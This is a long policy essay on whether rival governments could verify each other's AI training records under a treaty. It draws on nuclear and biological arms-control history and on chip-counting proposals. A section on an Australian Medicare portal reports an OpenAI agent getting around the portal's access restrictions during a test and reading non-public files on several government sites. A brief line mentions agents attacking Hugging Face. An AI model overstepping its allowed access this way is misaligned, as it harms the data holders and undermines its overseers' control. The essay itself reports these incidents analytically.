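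Relations between the United States and China are a poor basis for such an exchange. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall models from the American developer Anthropic, citing security flaws that they say allow American surveillance. American authorities have repeated industry claims that Chinese developers stole AI models, and the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. Each government would be handing its developers' files to a country that it publicly accuses of spying or theft.

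A verifying state could also allege a breach it knows didn't happen. If it claimed that a confidential file showed a training run above the threshold, the host state might have to reveal secrets to refute the claim. Commitments offer some protection. The host state could show the original file to a neutral expert, who could check it against the early hash and see whether the accuser had altered its copy. That wouldn't help if the accuser claimed to have secret intelligence about another data centre.

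Even a true denial may not help the host state. In December 2002 Iraq told the United Nations, in a declaration of about 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons. The declaration left many old questions unanswered, and the United States rejected it and invaded three months later. American investigators later found no stockpiles.

### What could take the place of a fine

The threat of economic loss can substitute for a fine. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to restrict trade to push both sides into a mutual deal. A government could also use this threat to enforce an agreement, by announcing in advance which trade it would restrict if it caught its partner making a false declaration.

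Chips could be a more precise tool than general trade. After President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Washington could limit how many are sold and use each shipment as leverage. A supplier can hold back the next delivery without going to court. But the leverage would shrink as China's own chips improved, and Huawei has predicted it will have a chip that matches the H200 in late 2027.

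Punishing another state also hurts the state that does it, which is a difficulty that domestic regulators seldom have. After Trump's trade war in 2025, effective Chinese retaliation led him to back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The deterrence condition for a state therefore needs one more term, q, the chance that the other side carries out its threat after discovering the lie. Lying pays if

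G > p × q × F

Suppose a secret run is worth $50 billion to the host state, the trade penalty would cost it $400 billion, and its rival has a 25 per cent chance of finding out. If the penalty is certain to follow discovery, the expected loss from lying is $100 billion, which is more than the run is worth. If the host state thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that its rival would impose the penalty, the expected loss falls to $40 billion, and the state can expect to gain by lying.

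China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay honoured in a 2026 student-journal contest, argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American firms in China because their commercial ties ran too deep. It argues that the prospects are better for AI, since only about two dozen labs work at the frontier in the United States and China, and most have ties to the state. So few labs would be easier to watch, but their ties to the state make collusion easier.

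International courts are slow even when they award money. The Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and won its main claims in 2005. As Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* explains, the Court fixed the reparations only in 2022, at $325 million in five yearly instalments, the last due in September 2026. The EU could fine a single developer with a €20 billion turnover about twice that total. The United States never paid Nicaragua under the 1986 judgment, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991.

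A verifying state can also respond to a breach by abandoning the limit. This threat is credible because the state may want to train a larger model anyway, but carrying it out would end the restraint the treaty was meant to secure.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Australia, which is not a rival of the United States, recently had to judge a US developer's account of its own conduct. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got around the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files.

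Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's statement that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

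The email described an agent's behaviour during a test, which is different from a provenance record, but it raised much the same problem of whether to believe the developer. Services Australia could check what had happened on its own servers. With help from its penetration testers, it confirmed the vulnerability by 15 September, then searched its logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI hadn't reported. It couldn't inspect OpenAI's systems, so it depended on the company to say when it first knew and where else its agents had been.

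That second part of the account grew over time. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mentioned three other government sites that OpenAI's agents might have visited, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites in total, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI need not have deceived anyone. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and even an honest developer can sign an incomplete statement if it hasn't finished reading its own logs.

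OpenAI's admission of the breach still deserved a good deal of weight, because the company had little to gain from inventing it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. But Australia had to independently check the company's assurance that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

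Australia could also put pressure on the company. Kwon flew in from the United States to answer questions, Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a taskforce began investigating whether anyone had committed an offence. None of this made the notice arrive sooner. Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the portal had belonged to China, officials there would also have had to ask whether American intelligence had used the agent and whether the story about medical research was a cover.

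### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

This account may be too gloomy about rivals that have to deal with each other for years. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, used OpenAI's Astra model to help draft a plan for a permanent dialogue. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recommends quarterly meetings in a neutral country, with working groups in between. Bishop argues that the two governments don't need a high level of trust to start, but he is sceptical that the politics will allow it.

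A state that deals regularly with a rival has something to lose if it is caught lying. Suppose a working treaty is worth 10 units a year to the host state, which values each year at 90 per cent of the one before. The future years are then worth 90 in total, and if lying carries a 20 per cent chance of losing them, the expected loss is 18. If the host state values each year at only half the one before, the future years are worth 10 and the expected loss falls to 2. A government that expects the AI race to be decided soon may well discount the future this heavily, so repeated dealings could do least to deter lying by the states that most need restraining.

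The host state also wants to know what its own developers are doing. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the US government had reason to want accurate logs even without a treaty. This interest makes a rogue developer less likely to succeed in falsifying its records. It offers less protection against a dishonest government, which can keep the accurate record for itself and send its rival a false one.

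Strong domestic institutions can also help a state's record carry weight with a rival. In 2001 Uganda set up a judicial inquiry under Justice David Porter into the plunder of the Congo's natural resources, and its judges cross-examined people who had been directly involved. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), both states accepted the inquiry's report, and the Court gave it weight. The US Senate played a similar part in the Nicaragua case, when it emerged there that the CIA's director had told a committee that President Reagan had approved the mining plan. In both cases, though, the institutions were most useful to the other side when they revealed something embarrassing to their own government. If Porter had cleared Uganda of everything, the Congo would have had less reason to accept his report.

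A regulator outside both countries might be more convincing. The European Commission answers to neither Washington nor Beijing, and its powers cover American and Chinese developers that sell their models in the EU. A government that ordered a developer to report a false total would also need European officials to accept it. China may still think the Commission is too close to Washington, and the Commission would need permission to share confidential information.

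Suppose all this persuaded the verifying state that the host government was behind only half of violations, instead of 97.5 per cent. Violators would then file clean records 60 per cent of the time, and a clean record would lower suspicion from 10 per cent to 60 in 960, or about 6 per cent. That is well below 9.8 per cent, but still nearly three times the domestic regulator's suspicion after reading the same record.

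## The view that a rival's records should be set aside for physical limits and intelligence

Advocates of physical limits want a verifying state to spend little effort on a rival's training records. The rival's government can have its developers write any log it likes, but it can't produce 100,000 advanced chips just by ordering it. These advocates want both sides to restrict the chips and factories that training needs, and to look for cheating with their *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state can use without the other side's help.

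The approach puts an upper limit on how much computing a rival could have done, without relying on the rival's logs. Suppose the verifying state is confident that its rival has at most 200 chips outside the buildings it watches, each as fast as those in the earlier example. Those chips would need 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, and about four years at 40 per cent utilisation.

Such a ceiling could lower suspicion much more than a declaration, which left it at 9.8 per cent. Suppose that chip counts and satellites would miss 30 of every 100 violators, including violators helped by their government. Finding nothing would then lower suspicion from 10 per cent to 30 in 930, or about 3 per cent. Whether a 30 per cent miss rate is realistic depends mainly on how much hardware a violator has to hide.

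### Counting chips from the factory onward

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A single machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins the parts of a finished AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its place in a controlled building, and halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. According to the paper, secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex.

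*The Closing Window* (2026) adds a rule about location. States would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and new chips could go only there. A large cluster found anywhere else would be a breach in itself, so nobody would have to establish what it had been running.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, already uses customs and production data to make rough estimates of how many AI chips each country has. The data come from many companies and governments, most of which had no AI treaty in mind when they compiled them, so a host state would find them harder to falsify than its own developer's logs.

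Electricity use is another clue. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling plant that such a site needs. But the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example would need only about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* claims that states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities. This is therefore much more plausible for the largest runs than for one just above 10^25 FLOP.

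### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the AI researcher David Krueger, published the most developed version of this view in a working paper in October 2026. They propose a "hardwired" pause of about ten years on training new frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which are for running finished models, for instance to answer a question.

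Inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so a manufacturer can build them permanently into a chip. The start-up Taalas already does this. Its HC1 chip contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and the company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, notes that nobody has published an independent test. The chip has some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, but its owner can't retrain the model itself. Such chips sell poorly while developers replace their models every few months, but Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make them more attractive.

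Inference-only chips would make most logs irrelevant to the treaty. A verifying state that finds 50,000 ordinary chips in a declared data centre has to rely on the developer to learn how they were used in earlier months. If the chips can only run approved models, the state has to check instead that they match the approved design. Inspectors could do this by examining chips taken at random from the production line. They would still need access to the factory, but there are far fewer factories than data centres.

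The hard part is dealing with existing chips that can train models. The plan is to register them, check that they aren't training anything new, and phase them out as replacements arrive. Fithian told Nautilus that owners would struggle to hide them because such expensive equipment shows up in invoices and tax filings. He also argued that only cheating on a huge scale would matter. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, at a site larger than Central Park.

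Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips could be located and governed. If the world had 20 million training-capable chips, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. Gathered in one place and running as in the earlier example, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, but they would need around two years to repeat a run that took 100,000 equally fast chips five months. The census might therefore be good enough to stop a rival from overtaking today's best models but useless for enforcing a low compute threshold.

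Stopping chip production matters because computing capacity grows quickly, by a factor of 2.6 in the past year according to Epoch AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both sides obey the rules but keep adding chips. At the start, the state that is behind would need 12 months of secret training to catch up with the frozen frontier. By month 24 it would need only 5.74 months, which leaves its rival much less time to notice and respond. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below the level the paper treats as critical for a voluntary agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres, calls for a five-year pause.

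An off-switch could limit the use of existing chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and works only if it receives a digitally signed licence for that number. The chip checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. Each licence needs a new number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. A smuggled chip would then stop working when its licence ran out. It is unclear who would hold the private key, since neither government would let the other switch off its data centres at will.

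### Inspectors in place of unfinished instruments

Some of the technical methods that would be ideal for verifying a treaty don't work yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. For instance, if there are no tamper-proof chips that report their location, a state can send someone to read the chips' serial numbers. The two governments could therefore start verification before the technology is ready if they accepted more intrusion.

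AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this idea further by proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading developers, with broad physical access and permission to read staff messages, code and measurements of chip use. Much of this material consists of the developer's own records, so the proposal moves away from a purely physical approach. But an inspector who can check a log against the machine it describes is in a much better position than a ministry that receives a copy of the log.

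To check each other's training records, rival governments would have to admit each other's experts to their most valuable laboratories, exposing the work done there. Counting chips reveals much less, which is a large part of its appeal.

### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons and took effect in 1975. At about the same time, it was greatly expanding its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. From 1987 its members exchanged yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet Union did not disclose its weapons programme in them.

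In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found their account plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

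The physical evidence had been suggestive but not conclusive. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter looks much the same whether it makes vaccine or anthrax. After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, British and American experts were able to visit four of its sites in January 1991. They saw test chambers and production equipment that were hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts still denied that there was an offensive programme.

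This case strongly supports setting a rival's declarations aside, because a government lied for years in the declarations it made under a treaty it had helped to create. It gives less support to the idea that satellites can replace declarations. Advocates of chip counting can reply that frontier AI, unlike germ weapons, requires a rare machine from a single supplier.

### Iraq's missing records

Iraq's case shows what can happen when a true claim has no records to support it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons, destroy them under international supervision, and provide a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes. Iraq submitted several documents under that name in the 1990s and had to revise them repeatedly as inspectors found errors and omissions.

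Iraq at first denied having had any biological weapons programme. When inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. But foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used well under a tonne a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germ agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after the minister who had run its weapons programmes defected that August.

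Iraq also said it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without the required supervision, but it had few records to prove this. Inspectors could dig up pieces of bombs and test the soil where Iraq said it had dumped anthrax, but they couldn't reliably work out how much had been there. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had given no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s.

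Iraq's earlier lies made inspectors doubt its later claims, and once the weapons were gone, it could no longer let inspectors watch their destruction. The hardwired pause would face a similar problem when owners scrapped old chips. If 5,000 registered chips were missing and a ministry said it had crushed them in 2028, its rival would want the serial numbers and preferably an inspector's signature from that day. Physical limits would therefore still require records, though of simpler events than a training run.

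### Objections to relying on physical evidence

Chip counts also depend on someone's inventory. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an indictment accusing the owner of a Californian server company of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with false paperwork about the buyers. It also cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, more than three times the number in the earlier example. Investigators reconstructed the shipments only months or years later, from shipping and payment records.

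Those smugglers were evading American export controls that the Chinese government opposed. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to stop such shipments, and each would be looking for the other's missing chips. This should make private smuggling harder, but it gives little reassurance about a government that hides chips itself and holds the tax files that might reveal them. The hardwired plan's proponents accept part of the objection, writing in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips, and that someone would have to monitor the factories strictly.

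Looking at a data centre from outside also doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or running one (inference). Electricity use may help, because during training thousands of chips usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a passive meter outside the chips could pick out this rhythm even when the operator hid training inside work declared as inference. Its test caught most of the disguised runs within a day. The method worked less well when the operator varied the amount of real work in each step. It would also need a meter on the right cable, so the host state would have to let someone install one.

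Intelligence has a different weakness, because the state that holds it often can't show it to anyone else. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite photographs and intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. He also described mobile germ laboratories, relying largely on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Other governments couldn't question the informant or examine most of the raw material. An American accusation about a secret Chinese data centre would meet at least as much doubt, and the United States might have to expose a valuable source to support it.

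A state that only wants to decide whether to stay in a treaty doesn't need to convince anyone else. It can also use secret intelligence to choose which building to inspect without explaining the choice, then let the inspectors find evidence it can share. This works only if the treaty allows inspections at short notice.

Better training methods may be the most serious long-term problem for the physical approach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a cap on computation alone wouldn't pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Suppose the computation needed to match a given model halves every year. The 20,000 missing chips would need about two years to repeat the large run today, but only five months if they started a little over two years from now. After five years, about 3,000 chips could repeat it in five months. *Is a pause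 enforceable*, a forum post that introduces *How to Catch a GPU*, raises the question of whether every policy has a point below which training runs are too small to police.

*The Closing Window* responds by also proposing to restrict research that would make training more efficient. But a few people can do some of that work with modest computers, and satellites would not detect them. Advocates can reply that a ten-year pause would be valuable even if it eventually had to end, and that hidden chips would wear out and could not be legally replaced.

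Physical evidence is also relevant to only some of the questions a treaty might raise. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes safety testing, evaluation results and model uses among the things states may want to verify. A treaty that allowed large training runs only if developers ran agreed tests would need evidence about those tests, which a count of chips can't provide.

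## The view that records are declarations to be checked against physical evidence

Arms-control negotiators have long worked with declarations from governments they distrust. They hold that a verifying state can use a rival's training record without believing it, because the record commits the host state to details that a later measurement can contradict. A state that has declared nothing can fit its story to whatever inspectors find, but one that has declared 10,000 chips running for 23 days has to explain a delivery of 15,000 chips or an electricity bill for 29 days.

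In the earlier example, violators filed clean records 98 per cent of the time, so a clean record lowered the probability of a violation only from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent. Suppose the treaty partners also take measurements that would expose half of the false records. Out of 1,000 cases, 49 violators would still look clean, along with 900 compliant states. A clean record that passed this check would therefore lower the probability of a violation to 49 in 949, or about 5 per cent.

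### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state sends the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. The report is correct if the material is there in the amounts and forms listed, which inspectors check by counting, weighing and taking samples. The agency also has to judge whether the report is complete.

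Completeness is harder to test, but physics helps. Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the form that bombs need. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a much larger depleted remainder with less. It can't create or destroy any on the way, so the accounts have to balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + in the depleted uranium + losses

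Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235, and declares 5 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent. The product contains 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so the other 995 kilograms of uranium should contain 2.61 kilograms, or about 0.26 per cent. If inspectors measure only 0.20 per cent, then 0.62 kilograms of uranium-235 is unaccounted for, enough for another 0.7 kilograms of product. It might be in a hidden store or stuck in the pipes. The gap might also be a measurement error, because a reading of the depleted uranium that was 0.06 percentage points too low would produce the same result.

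### South Africa's old operating records

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the country sent its initial report six weeks later. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the state's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the operating records of a closed pilot enrichment plant. The inspectors wanted more, and obtained accounting records, the records of a second plant, figures for imported material and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these happened to survive from as far back as the mid-1970s. The inspectors spot-checked the records for consistency and looked closely at periods when production fluctuated.

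The pilot plant's records agreed with one another and with the declared output of enriched uranium. But the uranium-235 accounts of both plants showed an apparent discrepancy. Managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully, but at the pilot plant they had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which they thought was worth little.

Explaining the discrepancy at the pilot plant took another year. By September 1993, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors had completed 22 missions to the country and more than 150 inspections. They had gone through many thousands of the pilot plant's records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its equipment. The discrepancy shrank to a size that normal uncertainty in such old records could explain. The inspectors also estimated how much highly enriched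 uranium the plant could have made and found this consistent with the amount declared. They had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second plant.

In March 1993, between the two reports, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. It had built six and made the uranium core for a seventh. The weapons agency had melted down the last of the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inspectors' 1992 finding that they had no evidence of missing material therefore held up well, but they had not discovered what the material had been for. They had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert with two shafts for underground nuclear tests, where officials showed them a building described as a store and workshop. Similarly, a training record could give a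 correct FLOP total without revealing anything about the model's purpose.

South Africa finished destroying its nuclear weapons programme's classified documents the day before de Klerk's announcement. Enough records survived for inspectors to match the weapons agency's figures for highly enriched uranium with the corporation's. They also compared identification numbers on leftover weapon parts with the log books that engineers had kept while building the weapons. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal.

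The IAEA team recommended destroying the surviving archive too, after three months, in case it helped someone else build a bomb. An AI treaty would face a similar conflict, because a model's code and parameters would be useful to inspectors but also to anyone who stole them.

South Africa's case gives some reason to think old records can be verified, but its government had already given up the weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. Even so, its accounts looked wrong for a year. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, poor measurements also caused 5 per cent of compliant states to fail the check. That would be 45 compliant states, alongside the 49 violators whose false records the check exposed. A state that found a mismatch would then know that its partner was almost as likely to be compliant as not. It would need to allow time for explanations, and it would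 need a partner willing to let it inspect its records.

### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report in May 1992. Officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a crude bomb, in a single operation in 1990. They said it came from a few damaged fuel rods removed from a small reactor at Yongbyon (Albright, *North Korean Plutonium Production*, 1994).

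Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled the plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories in Austria and elsewhere. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since reveals the date. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

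2^(t / 14.3) − 1

This comes to 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also compared the share of plutonium-240, which grows as fuel spends longer in a reactor. It was different in the waste and in the declared product, although both had supposedly come from the same rods. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but it couldn't explain the results from the glove boxes.

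The IAEA could tell from the samples that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. The extra plutonium might have been a few tens of grams if it came from an older research reactor, or several kilograms, enough for a bomb, if it came from undeclared rods from the Yongbyon reactor.

The answer was probably in the waste. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites near the plutonium plant. North Korea hadn't declared either site and had tried to disguise both, one of them with earth and landscaping. It called them military sites and refused to admit inspectors. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal that June.

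The reactor's fuel rods were further evidence. If inspectors had known where each rod had been in the core, they could have measured selected rods to check North Korea's claim that they had been there since 1986. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the rods very quickly and without keeping track of their positions. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, concludes that this made a historical analysis of the core virtually impossible. At the end of 1995, the IAEA still couldn't verify that the initial report was complete.

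This case is the best support for the arms-control view, but it also shows the view's main weakness. A few smears of plutonium contradicted North Korea's declaration within months, which gave the IAEA a specific discrepancy to take to its board and the UN Security Council. Without a declaration, the smears would have shown only that North Korea had separated plutonium, which it admitted. But North Korea still controlled the remaining evidence and could withhold or spoil it. The Security Council voted in response, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

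### The 18,822 pages

On 8 May 2008, during six-nation talks on ending its nuclear programme, North Korea gave an American delegation the operating records of the Yongbyon reactor and plutonium plant. They filled 18,822 pages in 314 volumes, according to Dawn's *N. Korea takes ‘important step’ to N-disclosure* (2008). The U.S. Department of State's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) dates the earliest to 1986 and says the department expected the records to cover all three of the country's operations to separate plutonium. The pages included daily logs, production notes and receipts, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*.

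Daily logs are useful because a reactor of this kind makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. At 25 megawatts for 300 days, it would make about 7.5 kilograms. Analysts could add up the logged power for every day since 1986, estimate the total plutonium produced, and check it against North Korea's declaration.

A forger could write false logs that added up correctly, so the estimate needs a physical check. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, describes one that works without a detailed operating history. The reactor's graphite blocks contain traces of other elements, whose isotope ratios change as the reactor runs, and the amount of change is directly related to the total plutonium made. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) studied how inspectors might reconstruct the reactor's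 operating history from its radioactive waste. North Korea could rewrite the logs but not the graphite or the waste, so to deceive inspectors it would need logs that matched both.

North Korea told American officials in November 2007 that it had produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium. The Arms Control Association reported that American intelligence estimates ranged from 35 to 40 kilograms at the low end to between 50 and 60 at the high end. The difference could amount to several bombs' worth of plutonium. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, thought inspectors could determine the true amount with high confidence if North Korea let them examine the waste and equipment.

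The Washington Times (2008) reported that Sung Kim, the diplomat who brought the papers back, said they appeared to be a complete set. He can only have meant that he saw no obvious gaps, because experts expected to need several weeks to translate and review the papers.

The paper itself became evidence in June, when analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages, although North Korea denied having an enrichment programme. The findings were preliminary, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*, and nobody knew how the documents might have come into contact with such a programme.

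The traces were very slight. *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, discusses reports that US military intelligence based its case for an active programme on a single particle, which it dated to about three and a half years earlier. Material that young could not have arrived on the equipment Pakistan supplied in the 1990s. The US Energy Department disagreed and thought Pakistani equipment could still be the source. Jeffrey Lewis, who writes the blog, doubted the date because a small particle only a few years old is extremely difficult to date.

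North Korea showed Hecker an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in November 2010, so the general suspicion was justified, whatever the particle's age. But the talks had already broken down in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples. In April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors at Yongbyon. As far as is publicly known, nobody has compared the 18,822 pages with the reactor's graphite.

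### Records that the other side has partly overheard

During a test flight, a long-range missile transmits *telemetry*, a stream of measurements such as its acceleration and the times its stages separate. Its engineers need this data to see how it performed. A rival that intercepts it can work out how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it could release. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each collected the other's telemetry using ships, aircraft and ground stations.

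Intercepting telemetry from a rival's missile tests is of little use if the signals are encrypted. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption that impeded verification, but the parties argued over what that covered. The much stricter START treaty, signed in 1991, required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests and, with narrow exceptions, banned encrypting or jamming it. After a test, the side that conducted it also had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them.

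The tapes were the testing state's own records, but it couldn't safely alter them because it didn't know which parts of the broadcast its rival had recorded. Suppose the rival had recorded a random 30 per cent of the broadcast, and the tester falsified five short passages at different points on the tape. The chance that the rival had recorded none of the five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If the rival had recorded nothing, it could not have caught the changes this way. The rival also tracked the missile by radar, so the accelerations on the tape had to fit the missile's observed path.

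New START, in force from 2011, relied less on telemetry and more on lists. The United States and Russia exchanged recordings of no more than five launches a year, and each chose which of its own launches to include. Twice a year, they exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases, with a unique identifier for each weapon. Between these exchanges, they sent more than 25,000 notifications in all about movements and other changes.

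Inspectors then checked the lists in up to ten surprise visits a year. On each visit, they received the declared number of warheads on each missile at the base and picked one missile to examine. If the host had given a false number for a tenth of its missiles, ten visits would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false number.

These exchanges stopped well before the treaty expired. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own lists, notifications and telemetry. New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the legal basis for restarting the exchanges. Two months later, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, described the challenges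 facing arms control as unprecedented.

The American and Russian governments can still watch each other's missile bases from space, but their old missile lists become less useful each time a missile moves. An AI declaration would go out of date faster, because a developer can start a new training run in an afternoon.

### Committing to everything and revealing a little

North Korea had a military reason to refuse a full declaration, since a list of its nuclear sites would also be a list of targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that North Korea write the whole declaration at the start but hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it, a string of 256 or 512 bits that its diplomats could bring on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time as negotiations progressed.

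The commitment covers many files at once, and Philippe and colleagues assign each file to a point on a map of North Korea. Grid lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart give 7 × 6 × 60 × 60 = 151,200 points. Each file describes the nuclear site at its point or records that there is none. Only about 100 to 200 points would have sites. To open one file, North Korea reveals it along with 18 intermediate hashes, and the other files stay secret.

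Each site's file also has an outer layer, which might give the facility's type and status, and an inner layer, which might give the numbers of warheads and missiles. North Korea could keep the inner layer closed until just before an inspection. The file includes a random number from an outsider, as evidence that North Korea didn't prepare the commitment before it received the number.

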